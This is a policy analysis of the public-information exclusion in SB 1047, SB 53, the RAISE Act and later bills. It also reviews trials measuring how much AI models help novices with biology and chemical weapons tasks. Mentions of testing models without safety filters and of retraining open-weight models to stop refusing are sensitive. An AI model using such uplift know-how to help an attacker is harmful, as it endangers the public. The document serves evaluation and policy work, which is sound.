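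Critics who knew about the clause but distrusted it could have objected to several things, including the missing burden of proof and the meaning of "ordinary person". Andreessen Horowitz and the Chamber both attacked the bill as vague but chose other examples. The clearest complaint about the clause came from the LessWrong reader who thought it protected very little. A lawyer who distrusted the exclusion might have kept quiet to avoid drawing attention to it, but there is no evidence that any did.

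The letters fit best with the explanation that critics objected on other grounds. The critics wrote mostly about open-source models, liability for other people's acts, compliance costs, the size thresholds, the lack of testing standards and the role of Congress. The exclusion addressed none of these complaints. Anthropic had similarly attributed the opposition to provisions that had little to do with preventing catastrophes, and Amodei wrote that the bill's supporters had underrated the problem of unnecessary burdens "until very late in the process".

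Even a critic who firmly believed the original objection had little reason to be satisfied. Suppose a company is certain that everything its chatbot can say about pathogens is already public and easy to find. If it is right, the exclusion protects it mainly from lawsuits over those answers, which it never expected to face. It must still write a safety protocol, hire auditors and report to the Attorney General every year, and these requirements look more pointless the surer it is that its model adds nothing to what is public.

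This also helps explain why critics kept using words like "speculative" and "theoretical" after every amendment. The exclusion defined which harms would count if they happened, but these critics doubted that such harms would happen at all. Only evidence about what models add could have changed their minds.

Public letters don't reliably show what people believed, because lobbyists choose arguments they expect to persuade a governor. Some critics may have thought that chatbots only repeat what is on the internet, but decided that arguments about costs and jobs would be more persuasive.

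### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom (2024) explained his veto in a message to the Senate on 29 September, objecting that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power instead of their actual risks. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous or more so, and that a law that ignored them could give the public "a false sense of security". The Chamber had made much the same point about size in both its letters.

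He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a system, such as whether it made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. That was a fair description of the protocol and the audits, which the bill would have required whatever the model was for. It was a less fair description of the rules on release, because the exclusion would have let a developer disregard the danger from an answer that could be found in a textbook.

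Newsom's remaining objection was that the bill lacked "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He did not define the phrase, which presumably means a study of how AI systems' abilities are developing. Here he sounded like Lofgren, who had told Wiener that she supported rules "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety". Newsom used exactly those words to praise the federal government's work on AI. The match shows how close their positions were, though it does not prove that he took the idea from her.

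Newsom wrote that he disagreed with anyone who saw "no problem here to solve" and that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. His message does not mention biological weapons, public information or the exclusion.

In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, 2024), Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and called it "patently absurd" to imply that the bill had no basis in empirical evidence. Lofgren welcomed the veto in *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024) and repeated that any framework for AI risk should rest on empirical data.

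Neither Newsom nor Wiener discussed how Newsom's point about small models affected the exclusion. If small models became as dangerous as large ones, the bill would not have covered them, and the small models' answers, as public information, could have helped developers of large models claim the exclusion.

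## Testing whether a model adds to public sources

A developer that relied on the exclusion would have needed evidence that it applied. Searching the web for each fact in a model's answers would not have been enough, because a model can also help by choosing and combining public facts. To measure that help, researchers have to compare how people work with and without the model.

The usual method is an *uplift trial*. Researchers randomly split volunteers into two groups and give everyone the same task. The control group can use the internet, and the other group can also use the model. Graders score the work, ideally without knowing who had the model. Because the groups are random, a large difference in scores is probably due to the model.

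Such a trial is relevant to two parts of SB 1047's definition of critical harm. Suppose 80 of 100 people find a method with the internet alone and 95 of 100 find it with the model. In a second trial, with a different method, the figures are 5 and 20. The model helps 15 more people in each trial, which is relevant to whether it "materially enabled" a harm. But the exclusion depends mostly on how many people succeed with the internet alone. An ordinary person could probably get the first method from public sources, but probably not the second.

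### The trials of January 2024

Two trials appeared in the weeks before Wiener introduced the bill. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest 2024) describes one by the research institute RAND, in which 15 teams of three people played attackers and wrote plans for a biological attack. All the teams could use the internet, and some could also use one of two unnamed chatbots. The chatbots made no significant difference to how workable the plans were, but with so few teams spread over four scenarios, the trial could have detected only a very large effect. RAND concluded that language models did not raise the risk of an attack. Walsh (2024) thought this might be an overstatement, because the teams had only written plans.

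The other trial, in OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), involved biology experts and students. GPT-4 gave them "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, and OpenAI considered the effect too small to be conclusive.

The internet was a reasonable substitute for the clause's public sources at that time, because the free models that might also have counted as public sources were still weak. But neither trial could rule out a moderate effect, and legislators had little other evidence.

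### Virology questions on a screen

Later tests found much larger effects, at least for work done on a computer. The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems in virology experiments. Each question lists several statements, and test-takers must pick out all the true ones to get it right. Experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except AI and colleagues, got about 22 percent right. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat 94 percent of virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to the AI evaluator METR (2026). Anthropic reported a score of 57 percent for its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

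If virologists with a search engine usually cannot find an answer in half an hour, an ordinary person is unlikely to have reasonable access to it. But the questions are deliberately difficult, and the scores don't measure how much of the information an attacker needs is equally hard to find.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested people closer to the clause's ordinary person. They gave 57 novices questions from eight sets of biology tasks, including the VCT, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The controls could search the web but had to avoid all language models, including the AI summaries in search results. On the VCT, the controls scored 5 percent, and novices who also had several leading models scored 28 percent, more than the experts.

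Across all eight sets, the models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, or roughly three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and a review article, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), repeats the description. But 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of success (the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing) rather than accuracy.

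The controls' low scores are good evidence that most of these answers were not reasonably accessible to people without training, at least within the time limits. But in one of the eight sets, a long virology design task, the models made no clear difference. The controls scored 0.58 and the novices with models scored 0.53. Zhang and colleagues had given every participant the published paper containing the key method for this task. They suspect that this removed most of the models' advantage, because nobody had to search the literature.

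If they are right, much of a model's help can come from finding the right public document. The obscure thesis is such a case, and the August wording treated it more strictly. The evidence from this one task is weak, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

### Novices in a laboratory

The skeptics had also argued that laboratory work, more than information, was the main obstacle. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this in the largest trial of its kind so far, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices worked in a laboratory with a harmless virus, on tasks that modeled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals and safety training but no protocols or instruction in technique. Seventy-six had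 only the internet, and the other 77 also had the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

Five of the 76 controls (6.6 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with four of the 77 people with models (5.2 percent). The difference was not statistically significant, and the data were consistent with the models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

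The trial's result was uncertain because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Biosecurity experts and professional forecasters also overestimated success, predicting 12 and 27 percent.

Partial progress gave clearer signs of some uplift. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the group with models reached the step. In cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), 69 percent of that group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the controls. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated an uplift of 1.42 times for a typical task, with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to 2.62.

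These numbers would have mattered in court, where the Attorney General would have had to show that an attack more likely than not depended on the model. If a model multiplies an attacker's chance of success by 1.42, there is about a 30 percent probability that a given successful attack depended on it. If it multiplies the chance by 3.5, as in the on-screen tests, the probability is about 71 percent. Neither figure transfers directly to a real attack, but a court could have reached opposite results depending on which trial it thought more relevant.

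The exclusion is harder to apply to the control group's results. Five controls found and used everything they needed with only a web browser, so all of it was public in some sense. The other 71 did not finish, and the trial cannot show how many lacked information and how many lacked skill. The controls' success at cell culture weakens the idea that people can learn such techniques only from a mentor. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. An ordinary person can watch a free video, so some practical know-how may be public too.

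Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, later reviewed the participants' chats and laboratory notebooks with colleagues at RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization. One task began with choosing the right materials on a computer. According to the notebooks, only 29 people with models used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of them (41 percent) succeeded. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people with models as choosing correctly, so the 12 successes had suggested that most of them failed at the laboratory bench.

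Many participants had therefore failed before their lab skills could matter, often because the models had given them bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and they expect that new trials could show more uplift. That seems likely, although better advice will not help everyone equally. The 29 who chose correctly may already have been more capable than the rest.

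Mak and other SecureBio scientists go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four colleagues, 2026), arguing that the simplest route to misusing biology takes only basic laboratory skills. If they are right, the need for skill that skeptics emphasize would protect the public less than Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's history of state weapons programs suggests. The low completion rate in the laboratory trial is some evidence against their argument, but the participants had only eight weeks.

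### Developers' own trials

AI companies also run trials and publish the results in *system cards*, which describe a new model's abilities and safety. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports that, after its trials, the company could not rule out that Opus 4 gave the kind of help that called for its stricter ASL-3 safeguards, and released the model with them. According to Zhang and colleagues, such trials had tended to include only around 8 to 10 people.

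Anthropic's trial of Claude Mythos Preview is the closest match to Calvin's example of a synthesis of virology papers. Biologists with doctorates but no weapons background had 16 hours to write a full laboratory protocol for a virus that is difficult to produce, though the method is published. Six had only the internet, and 12 also had a version of the model without safeguards. Graders looked for 18 possible errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The protocols written with the model had 4.3 of these errors on average, significantly fewer than the internet-only group's. But nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best one had two of the errors.

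The exclusion would probably not have covered such a protocol. If biologists with doctorates cannot put it together from public sources in 16 hours, an ordinary person can hardly do so. But the model's users did not fully put it together either, so the Attorney General might still have struggled to show that the model materially enabled an attack.

Chemical weapons were in the same item of SB 1047's definition. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 gave significant uplift in a trial in which seven chemists with doctorates had the model and three had only the internet. With three people in the control group, one unusually strong or weak chemist could have changed the result substantially.

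Anthropic also asks outside experts to test its models and rate their help with weapons on a scale from 0 to 4. A score of 0 means the model gave nothing useful beyond "textbooks/simple web search". A score of 1 means it combined published work about as well as a specialist with a year or two of experience. The exclusion would stop applying roughly between these two scores, because an ordinary person can do a simple search but can't combine published work as well as a junior specialist.

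In September 2026, biology experts gave Claude Mythos 5.1 a median score of 2, meaning that it provides specific information that saves an expert meaningful time, according to Anthropic. By that score, the model was well outside the exclusion. But the experts estimated what a search would have found, and nobody ran one to compare. Chemistry experts also disagreed with each other, with two rating the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and a third giving it a 0.

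Anthropic has compared specialists and non-specialists more directly in a harmless exercise on protecting crops from disease. In June 2026, all the teams had Mythos 5, and two of the three led by general microbiologists beat all three led by plant-disease specialists. In September, with Mythos 5.1, the specialists did slightly better, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart. A model that almost erases the difference between specialists and other biologists gives people what the ordinary-person limit treated as nonpublic. Every team leader had a doctorate in biology, so the exercise is weaker evidence of what a complete beginner could do with the model.

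### Volunteers and ordinary people

SB 1047 did not define an ordinary person, but trial volunteers differ from one under almost any plausible definition. In the laboratory trial, 81 percent were undergraduates and half came from biology-related fields. Of Zhang and colleagues' 57 novices, 47 had a background in science or engineering and could program. Anthropic's volunteers mostly had doctorates.

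Educated volunteers can find and understand more online than most people, so testing them tends to make information look more public than it is. A developer could have misused this by testing only biologists, finding that they did equally well with and without its model, and concluding that the information was public, even though an ordinary person might have found none of it.

Other features of the trials can make public sources seem less useful than they are. In the laboratory trial, the control group could read internet forums but could not post questions, email anyone or study at home. An ordinary person can ask a librarian or spend a year on a problem. A low control score may therefore reflect these rules as well as the difficulty of the search.

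The two halves of the legal definition also need different volunteers. The exclusion depends only on what an ordinary person can do, whoever the attacker is, so ordinary people are suitable volunteers. To test whether a model "materially enabled" harm, the volunteers should resemble likely attackers, who may know much more. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from models than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. A trial with novices could therefore test public access fairly well but underestimate the danger.

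### From a plan to a weapon

Most of these trials ended with a written answer or plan. A high grade shows that a model supplied something an internet search did not, but not that anyone could carry out the plan. Anthropic noted that even a perfect score in its virology trial would leave a large gap between the protocol and its execution, because the work is hard even for experts. This limitation matters less for the exclusion, which concerned information, than for the rest of the definition, which required mass casualties.

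The laboratory trial came closer, but its participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and their tasks were separate and sometimes simplified. They did not have to buy equipment, avoid suspicion or spread anything, so the trial offers no evidence on whether models help with those steps.

Average scores can also hide the rare cases that matter most for catastrophic risk. If a model gives one person in a thousand the one thing they were missing and makes no difference to the rest, the average barely changes. Trials with a few dozen volunteers will usually miss such a case.

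### Whether the control group may use AI

The biggest mismatch between these trials and the exclusion is the baseline. The trials usually compared people using AI with a control group that had none. The exclusion compared a covered model with all public sources other than covered models, and those sources included non-covered AI models.

Suppose that 5 percent of people can solve a problem with a search engine, 20 percent with a free non-covered model and 25 percent with a new covered model. In a trial where the control group has only the internet, the covered model multiplies success by five. If the control group can also use the free model, the covered model multiplies success by 1.25. Now suppose the free model improves until it also reaches 25 percent. The covered model then provides no uplift compared with the free model, although it is as useful to an attacker as before and more people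 can now get the same help.

Internet access without AI is also becoming an artificial condition to test. Hong and colleagues had to block AI tools, including the summaries that search engines show above their results, on the participants' devices and on the network. Four of the 76 controls still admitted to using AI occasionally.

Open-weight models have become much more capable without necessarily passing SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company first trained its open-weight model Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, with 23.4 billion parameters active at a time. By a common rule of thumb (six operations per active parameter per token), this took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. Later training added many more operations, but probably not enough to reach the threshold. In that case, Beam would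 have been a non-covered model, and a covered model's developer could have cited Beam's answers as public if an ordinary person could get them. Beam refuses or deflects 88.9 percent of harmful requests in the company's tests, but people can retrain an open-weight model to stop it refusing.

In its own small trial, Reflection AI compared written plans that novices made with Beam to plans made with a competing AI model, Kimi K3, to see what Beam would add to the risk. The results were not statistically significant. Using another model as the baseline fits the clause better than an internet-only comparison does, provided that Kimi K3 would itself have been below the bill's thresholds.

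Anthropic's virology trial shows how hard it is to measure differences between models. Biologists made an average of 6.6 fatal errors with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with the newer Mythos Preview, but an earlier group made 5.6 with Opus 4.5, which is older than both. That group had four days to complete the task instead of three, although everyone had the same 16 hours of working time. Differences like these may come partly from the schedule or from chance, since each group had about ten people.

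The companies' safety policies use other baselines. Anthropic measured Mythos Preview's uplift against "tools available in 2023". Its announcement of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 described uplift more loosely, as harmful help that people "couldn't have received from other sources", such as search engines. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework compared a model's help to novices with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 focused on the additional expected harm from a model's help and did not define it relative to the tools of a particular year.

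Anthropic's looser wording is closest to SB 1047's. It depends on where else people could get the help, so its baseline rises as other sources improve, unlike one fixed at 2021 or 2023. If a company's new commercial model gave the same dangerous help in 2026 as a free model, a company using a fixed baseline would find that its model gives large uplift and needs strong safeguards. Under SB 1047, the same company could have claimed the exclusion.

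A baseline fixed at one year avoids the problem in the 5 June draft, where each new model could add a little more danger than the last until the total was large. It also keeps a company from discounting a danger just because its rivals created the same one. But it can hold a developer responsible for help that would be freely available even without its model. A moving baseline is better for judging what one release adds, while a fixed one better shows how much AI as a whole has changed the danger.

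A trial designed for the clause would need three groups of people without specialist training. The first would have the internet, the second would also have the best non-covered models, and the third would have all of these plus the covered model. The second group's results would show whether the information was public, and the difference between the second and third groups' results would show what the covered model added.

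Such a trial would have to be large. If 5 percent of the second group succeeded, as in the laboratory trial, the researchers would need more than 400 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling to 10 percent. That is over 1,200 people in total, about eight times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited. During their eight-week trial, OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1. They published the results six months later. By then a developer would have had to repeat the trial with newer free models to know what was still unavailable to the public.

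## How SB 53 and later bills rewrote the exclusion

A developer that relied on SB 1047's exclusion would have had to keep checking what the newest free models could do. SB 53, California's later law on the largest AI models, does not require this. Wiener also wrote SB 53, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. It requires developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents, but it does not forbid them from releasing a dangerous model.

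SB 53 has its own public-information exclusion. The enacted text, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), excludes from "catastrophic risk" the risk from information that a model outputs if the public can also get it "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model.

| Element | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| What the exclusion removes | Harms "caused or materially enabled" by the information | "A foreseeable and material risk" from the information |
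| How easy access must be | "Reasonably" accessible | No limit |
| Who must have access | "An ordinary person" | No limit |
| How closely the source must match | No requirement | "In a substantially similar form" |
| Sources that do not count | Covered models and their derivatives | All foundation models |

Without the words "reasonably" and "ordinary person", information can be public even if few people could find or understand it. The thesis in a library basement arguably counts as public again, as it did under the June 2024 wording.

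The requirement of similar form makes up for part of this. SB 1047's test depended on what information a person could get, while SB 53's compares the model's output with a published source. SB 53 does not define "form". A model that rewords a published protocol but keeps its steps has surely produced output in a similar form. One that turns a dense journal article into a checklist for beginners probably has not, since the new form is most of what makes the answer useful. Translation is harder to classify. If the only source is in Russian and the model gives the same steps in English, the content is identical, but an attacker who reads no Russian could not have used the original.

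The new test also makes uplift trials less important as evidence. A developer could claim the exclusion by citing a single matching document, even if every volunteer in a trial failed to find it.

SB 53 defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. The definition has no minimum size, so even a small, free chatbot cannot serve as a public source. This addresses most of the Privacy Committee's 2024 concern that "public" information might come from another advanced AI. It also stops a developer from creating its own public source by training a small chatbot on a large one's answers.

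But if a user posts a chatbot's dangerous text online, a developer can still argue that the source is the website. A specialized biology model trained only on protein or DNA sequences may not be a foundation model, so its output could still count as public. In his veto message, Newsom had warned about small, specialized models.

### The earlier cases under the new words

If a model repeats a page that anyone can find, the result is the same under both laws, because the page is public and has the same form as the output.

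The result can change if the facts are spread over several pages. Suppose ten popular websites each explain one step of a process, and any patient reader could combine them in an afternoon. SB 1047's exclusion would probably have applied, because an ordinary person could reasonably get all the information. Under SB 53, the developer would have to show that the combined answer exists somewhere in a similar form. It could argue that ten sources together are enough, since courts often read a singular word like "source" to include the plural, but the word "form" suggests that separate pages might not match the combined answer closely enough.

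A combination of specialist papers would probably fall outside SB 1047's exclusion because an ordinary person could not have made it, and outside SB 53's because nobody has published it. If a specialist has published a technical review that combines the papers in the same way, SB 53's exclusion applies to a model's answer that closely resembles the review. SB 1047's exclusion might still not have applied, because an ordinary person might not understand the review. Calvin's example of a synthesis of obscure virology papers therefore remains a risk under SB 53 only until someone publishes a similar synthesis.

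The clearest reversal is in the treatment of help that a free chatbot also gives. SB 1047's exclusion could have covered this help, but SB 53's cannot, however good or popular the free chatbot is. The internet-only control groups in most uplift trials matched SB 1047's baseline poorly but fit this part of SB 53 better. A developer can still argue that its model did not "materially contribute" to a harm if the attacker would have used the free chatbot instead, but that argument depends on evidence about likely attackers.

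Help with a failed experiment is also easier to classify now, because a diagnosis that depends on what one person did in a laboratory is unlikely to exist in a similar form elsewhere.

### The exclusion's arrival in 2025

The exclusion entered SB 53 late. The definition of catastrophic risk in the bill's 8 July text had no such exclusion, as shown in *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 16 July. The committee's summary of its proposed amendments does not mention one either. At the hearing, Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce asked for definitions, including that of catastrophic risk, to be "simplified and narrowed", according to CalMatters.

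The 5 September text contained the exclusion. In a second analysis, for a hearing on 11 September, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed it among changes made "to address opposition concerns", along with the removal of independent audits and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The committee did not say which opponent had wanted the exclusion. The Chamber's request could explain it, but that request concerned the definitions in general.

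The 2024 exclusion had replaced a more generous test, but the 2025 exclusion was a concession to opponents. That may explain why the 2025 version omitted the ordinary-person limit, which had made the exclusion less useful to developers.

The September analysis also gives a reason of principle, but for SB 53's whole definition of catastrophic risk rather than for the exclusion alone. After his veto, Newsom had convened a group of experts to recommend a policy on the largest models. They advised legislators to focus on marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond that of older technologies such as search engines. The committee presented the definition as a way of doing this. It wrote that a search engine might direct someone to information about the deadliest pathogens, but a frontier model could combine that information and guide the person in making a previously unknown pathogen.

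The committee's reasoning is much like Wiener's contrast in May 2024 between a bomb recipe and a novel weapon, and it leaves out the same case, a known pathogen made from published research. The committee applied this reasoning to the definition's list of dangerous abilities and did not mention the exclusion in that passage. The exclusion is a rough measure of marginal risk. It can exclude a large risk if the model finds a published document that the attacker would have missed, and still cover a small one if the model's answer is unpublished but barely useful.

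### Thresholds and "expert-level assistance"

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer, by building, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident. The July draft had set the casualty threshold at more than 100 people. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning by its developer, regardless of training cost.

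The weapons item covers a model "providing expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Unlike under SB 1047, an attack that contaminated a city center could qualify on property damage alone.

The phrase "expert-level" also narrows the exclusion's role. Most answers that anyone could find in textbooks or on popular websites are not expert-level assistance, so SB 53 would not cover them even without the exclusion. The exclusion matters mainly for information that is both expert-level and published, such as the technical review. Removing "ordinary person" makes the most difference in those cases.

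SB 53 kept SB 1047's exclusion for models combined with other software. It dropped the catch-all item for other grave harms and added an exclusion for lawful activity of the federal government. Anthropic, which supported SB 53, had asked unsuccessfully in July 2024 for the catch-all item to be removed and for something close to the federal exclusion.

### Why less depends on the exclusion

SB 1047's definition of critical harm determined whether a developer could release a model, while SB 53's mostly determines what a developer has to write down. Senator Scott Wiener told the committee in July that SB 53 was "a transparency Bill, not a liability Bill". *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from his office, says the bill creates no new liability for harms caused by AI systems.

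Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they test for catastrophic risk and respond to it. When they release a model, they must also summarize their assessment results. A developer could use the exclusion to leave some risks out of these documents, but it would gain little, because mentioning a risk does not prevent the release and the developer may redact details that would endanger public safety.

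The exclusion could affect whether a developer has to report an attack. Developers have 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about harm resulting from a catastrophic risk. If the danger came only from information in a published paper, the developer could argue that no such risk existed and that it had nothing to report. But reporting would usually cost far less than a dispute over whether a report was necessary, so a cautious developer would probably report the harm anyway.

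The exclusion may matter more for what companies and their employees say. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer might announce that its model poses no catastrophic risk even though the model gives expert-level help with a weapon. That could be true under the law's definition if all of the help closely follows published reviews, although most readers would take it to mean that the model could not help anyone make a weapon. The law also exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

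The same definition limits one of the law's protections for whistleblowers. The law protects employees who work on the most serious risks if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. A company could argue that the danger came from public information, but an employee who had reasonably believed otherwise would still be protected. An employee who reported a breach of the disclosure rules would not need to show any danger.

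### New York's causation test

When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in December 2025, it had no exclusion for publicly available information. That version, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, that a large developer "caused or materially enabled" by using, storing or releasing a frontier model. It barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm.

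Under New York's definition, harm inflicted by another person counted only if the developer's activities were a "substantial factor" in it, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities, and better design, security or safety procedures could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. These conditions specified much of what SB 1047 had left courts to decide about the meaning of "materially enabled".

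For a page at the top of a web search, this test would usually give the same result as an exclusion, because an attacker who could find the page so easily hardly needed the model. But the result would also depend on the attacker. If the model summarized papers for a trained virologist who could have summarized them herself, the developer would have a good case in New York, although SB 1047's exclusion would not have covered the summary. If the model led a beginner to an obscure thesis, the thesis's public availability would not decide the result.

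MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) says that Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace all of it with California's law. She and the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, agreed to replace much of this version's text. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026).

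The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the original article and adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk, copying the public-information exclusion word for word. It removed the three-part test for harm by another person and the ban on deploying models with an unreasonable risk. It kept the 72-hour deadline for developers to report an incident, which is stricter than California's, and preserved a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for a harm.

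### Illinois's three bills

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in early July 2026, making Illinois the third state with such a law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The bill's engrossed text also copied California's exclusion word for word (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). Unlike California and New York, Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

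Two other Illinois proposals show how much an exclusion's effect depends on the rest of a bill. Anthropic supported SB 3261 and OpenAI supported SB 3444, according to Fortune (2026).

Illinois's SB 3261, introduced as the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, combined California's exclusion with a ban on using or deploying a model that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk. Much as in SB 1047, the exclusion would have helped determine which models a developer could release. If a model's only dangerous ability was to reproduce an expert review that few people could find, the developer could have argued that the ban did not apply. In California, the same argument affects only disclosures and reports.

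As introduced, Illinois's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, had no exclusion for publicly available information. It would have protected a developer from liability for critical harms if the developer had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a report on the model. The bill defined critical harm as death or serious injury for at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, "caused or materially enabled" by a frontier model.

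An exclusion for publicly available information could have worked against developers in SB 3444. The bill protected them from liability only for critical harms, so excluding harms caused by public information from that category would have left those harms to ordinary law. The developer would then have needed another defense, such as arguing that the attacker did not need the model. Experts told Fortune in April that the bill was unlikely to pass.

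### Federal and model bills

A federal discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, largely follows the state laws' definition of catastrophic risk, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 22 July 2026) changes the definition more. Its weapons item covers "assistance that is not publicly available" instead of expert-level assistance, and adds cyber weapons. The bill also keeps California's exclusion, so it addresses public availability twice.

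The exclusion does not count foundation models as public sources, but the weapons item has no such limit. If a free chatbot already gives the same help, a developer could argue that the help is "publicly available" and so outside the weapons item, even though the exclusion does not apply. Accepting that argument would reopen the gap that California closed. A court might reject it because it would make the exclusion's limit nearly pointless for weapons.

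This definition would also matter more than California's. Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed outside organizations would assess whether the largest developers have reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's benefits to outweigh it. Risks outside the definition would not count in that assessment.

| Law or bill | Public-information exclusion | Causation wording | What the definition affects |
|---|---|---|---|
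| SB 1047, final text | Yes, with the ordinary-person limit | "Caused or materially enabled" | Release and safeguards |
| SB 53 | Yes, with "substantially similar form" | "Materially contribute" | Disclosure and reporting |
| RAISE Act, December 2025 | No | "Caused or materially enabled", with a three-part test for harm by another person | Deployment and safeguards |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Same as SB 53 | "Materially contribute" | Disclosure and reporting |
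| Illinois SB 315, engrossed | Same as SB 53 | "Materially contribute" | Disclosure, reporting and audits |
| Illinois SB 3261, as introduced | Same as SB 53 | "Materially contribute" | Deployment, disclosure and reporting |
| Illinois SB 3444, as introduced | No | "Caused or materially enabled" | Protection from liability |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Same as SB 53, plus "not publicly available" in the weapons item | "Materially contribute" | Disclosure and outside assessment |

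Every text in the table has causation wording. Liability proposals outside Illinois also rely on causation. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) defines catastrophic harm as certain harms "caused by an AI model", such as the deaths of at least 100 people. Its threshold can include deaths over 12 months, while SB 53 counts only those from a single incident. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025) would make developers pay for certain injuries that a model "factually and proximately caused", however careful they had been, with no minimum number of victims. Under wording like this, the public availability of information is one piece of evidence about whether the attacker needed the model.

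### The exclusion in practice as of December 2026

Of the three states' exclusions, only California's is in force in December 2026. New York's amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois's law takes effect the same day, but its audit requirement starts a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

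It is hard to tell from public documents how often developers have relied on California's exclusion. A developer that decides the exclusion covers an incident can leave it unreported, and SB 53 does not require the developer to publish that decision. Reports that developers do file are exempt from the state's public records law. Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized summary each year, but only of incidents it has reviewed.

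The published frameworks could be more informative, because they must describe the thresholds a company uses to identify catastrophic risk, but a company may choose a baseline without considering the exclusion. For information published since 2023, the 2023 baseline that Anthropic used for Claude Mythos Preview is stricter than the exclusion. Comparing a model with today's textbooks and websites comes closer to SB 53's test, but a company may choose that comparison only because it is a sensible way to measure what the model adds.

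An enforcement case would be clearer evidence, particularly if the Attorney General sued over an unreported attack and the developer cited the exclusion in its defense. Illinois's auditors may also see how companies apply the exclusion, since the engrossed bill gives them access to unredacted versions of developers' published documents. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions of which models and developers the law covers. Its review does not include the definition of catastrophic risk or its exclusions.
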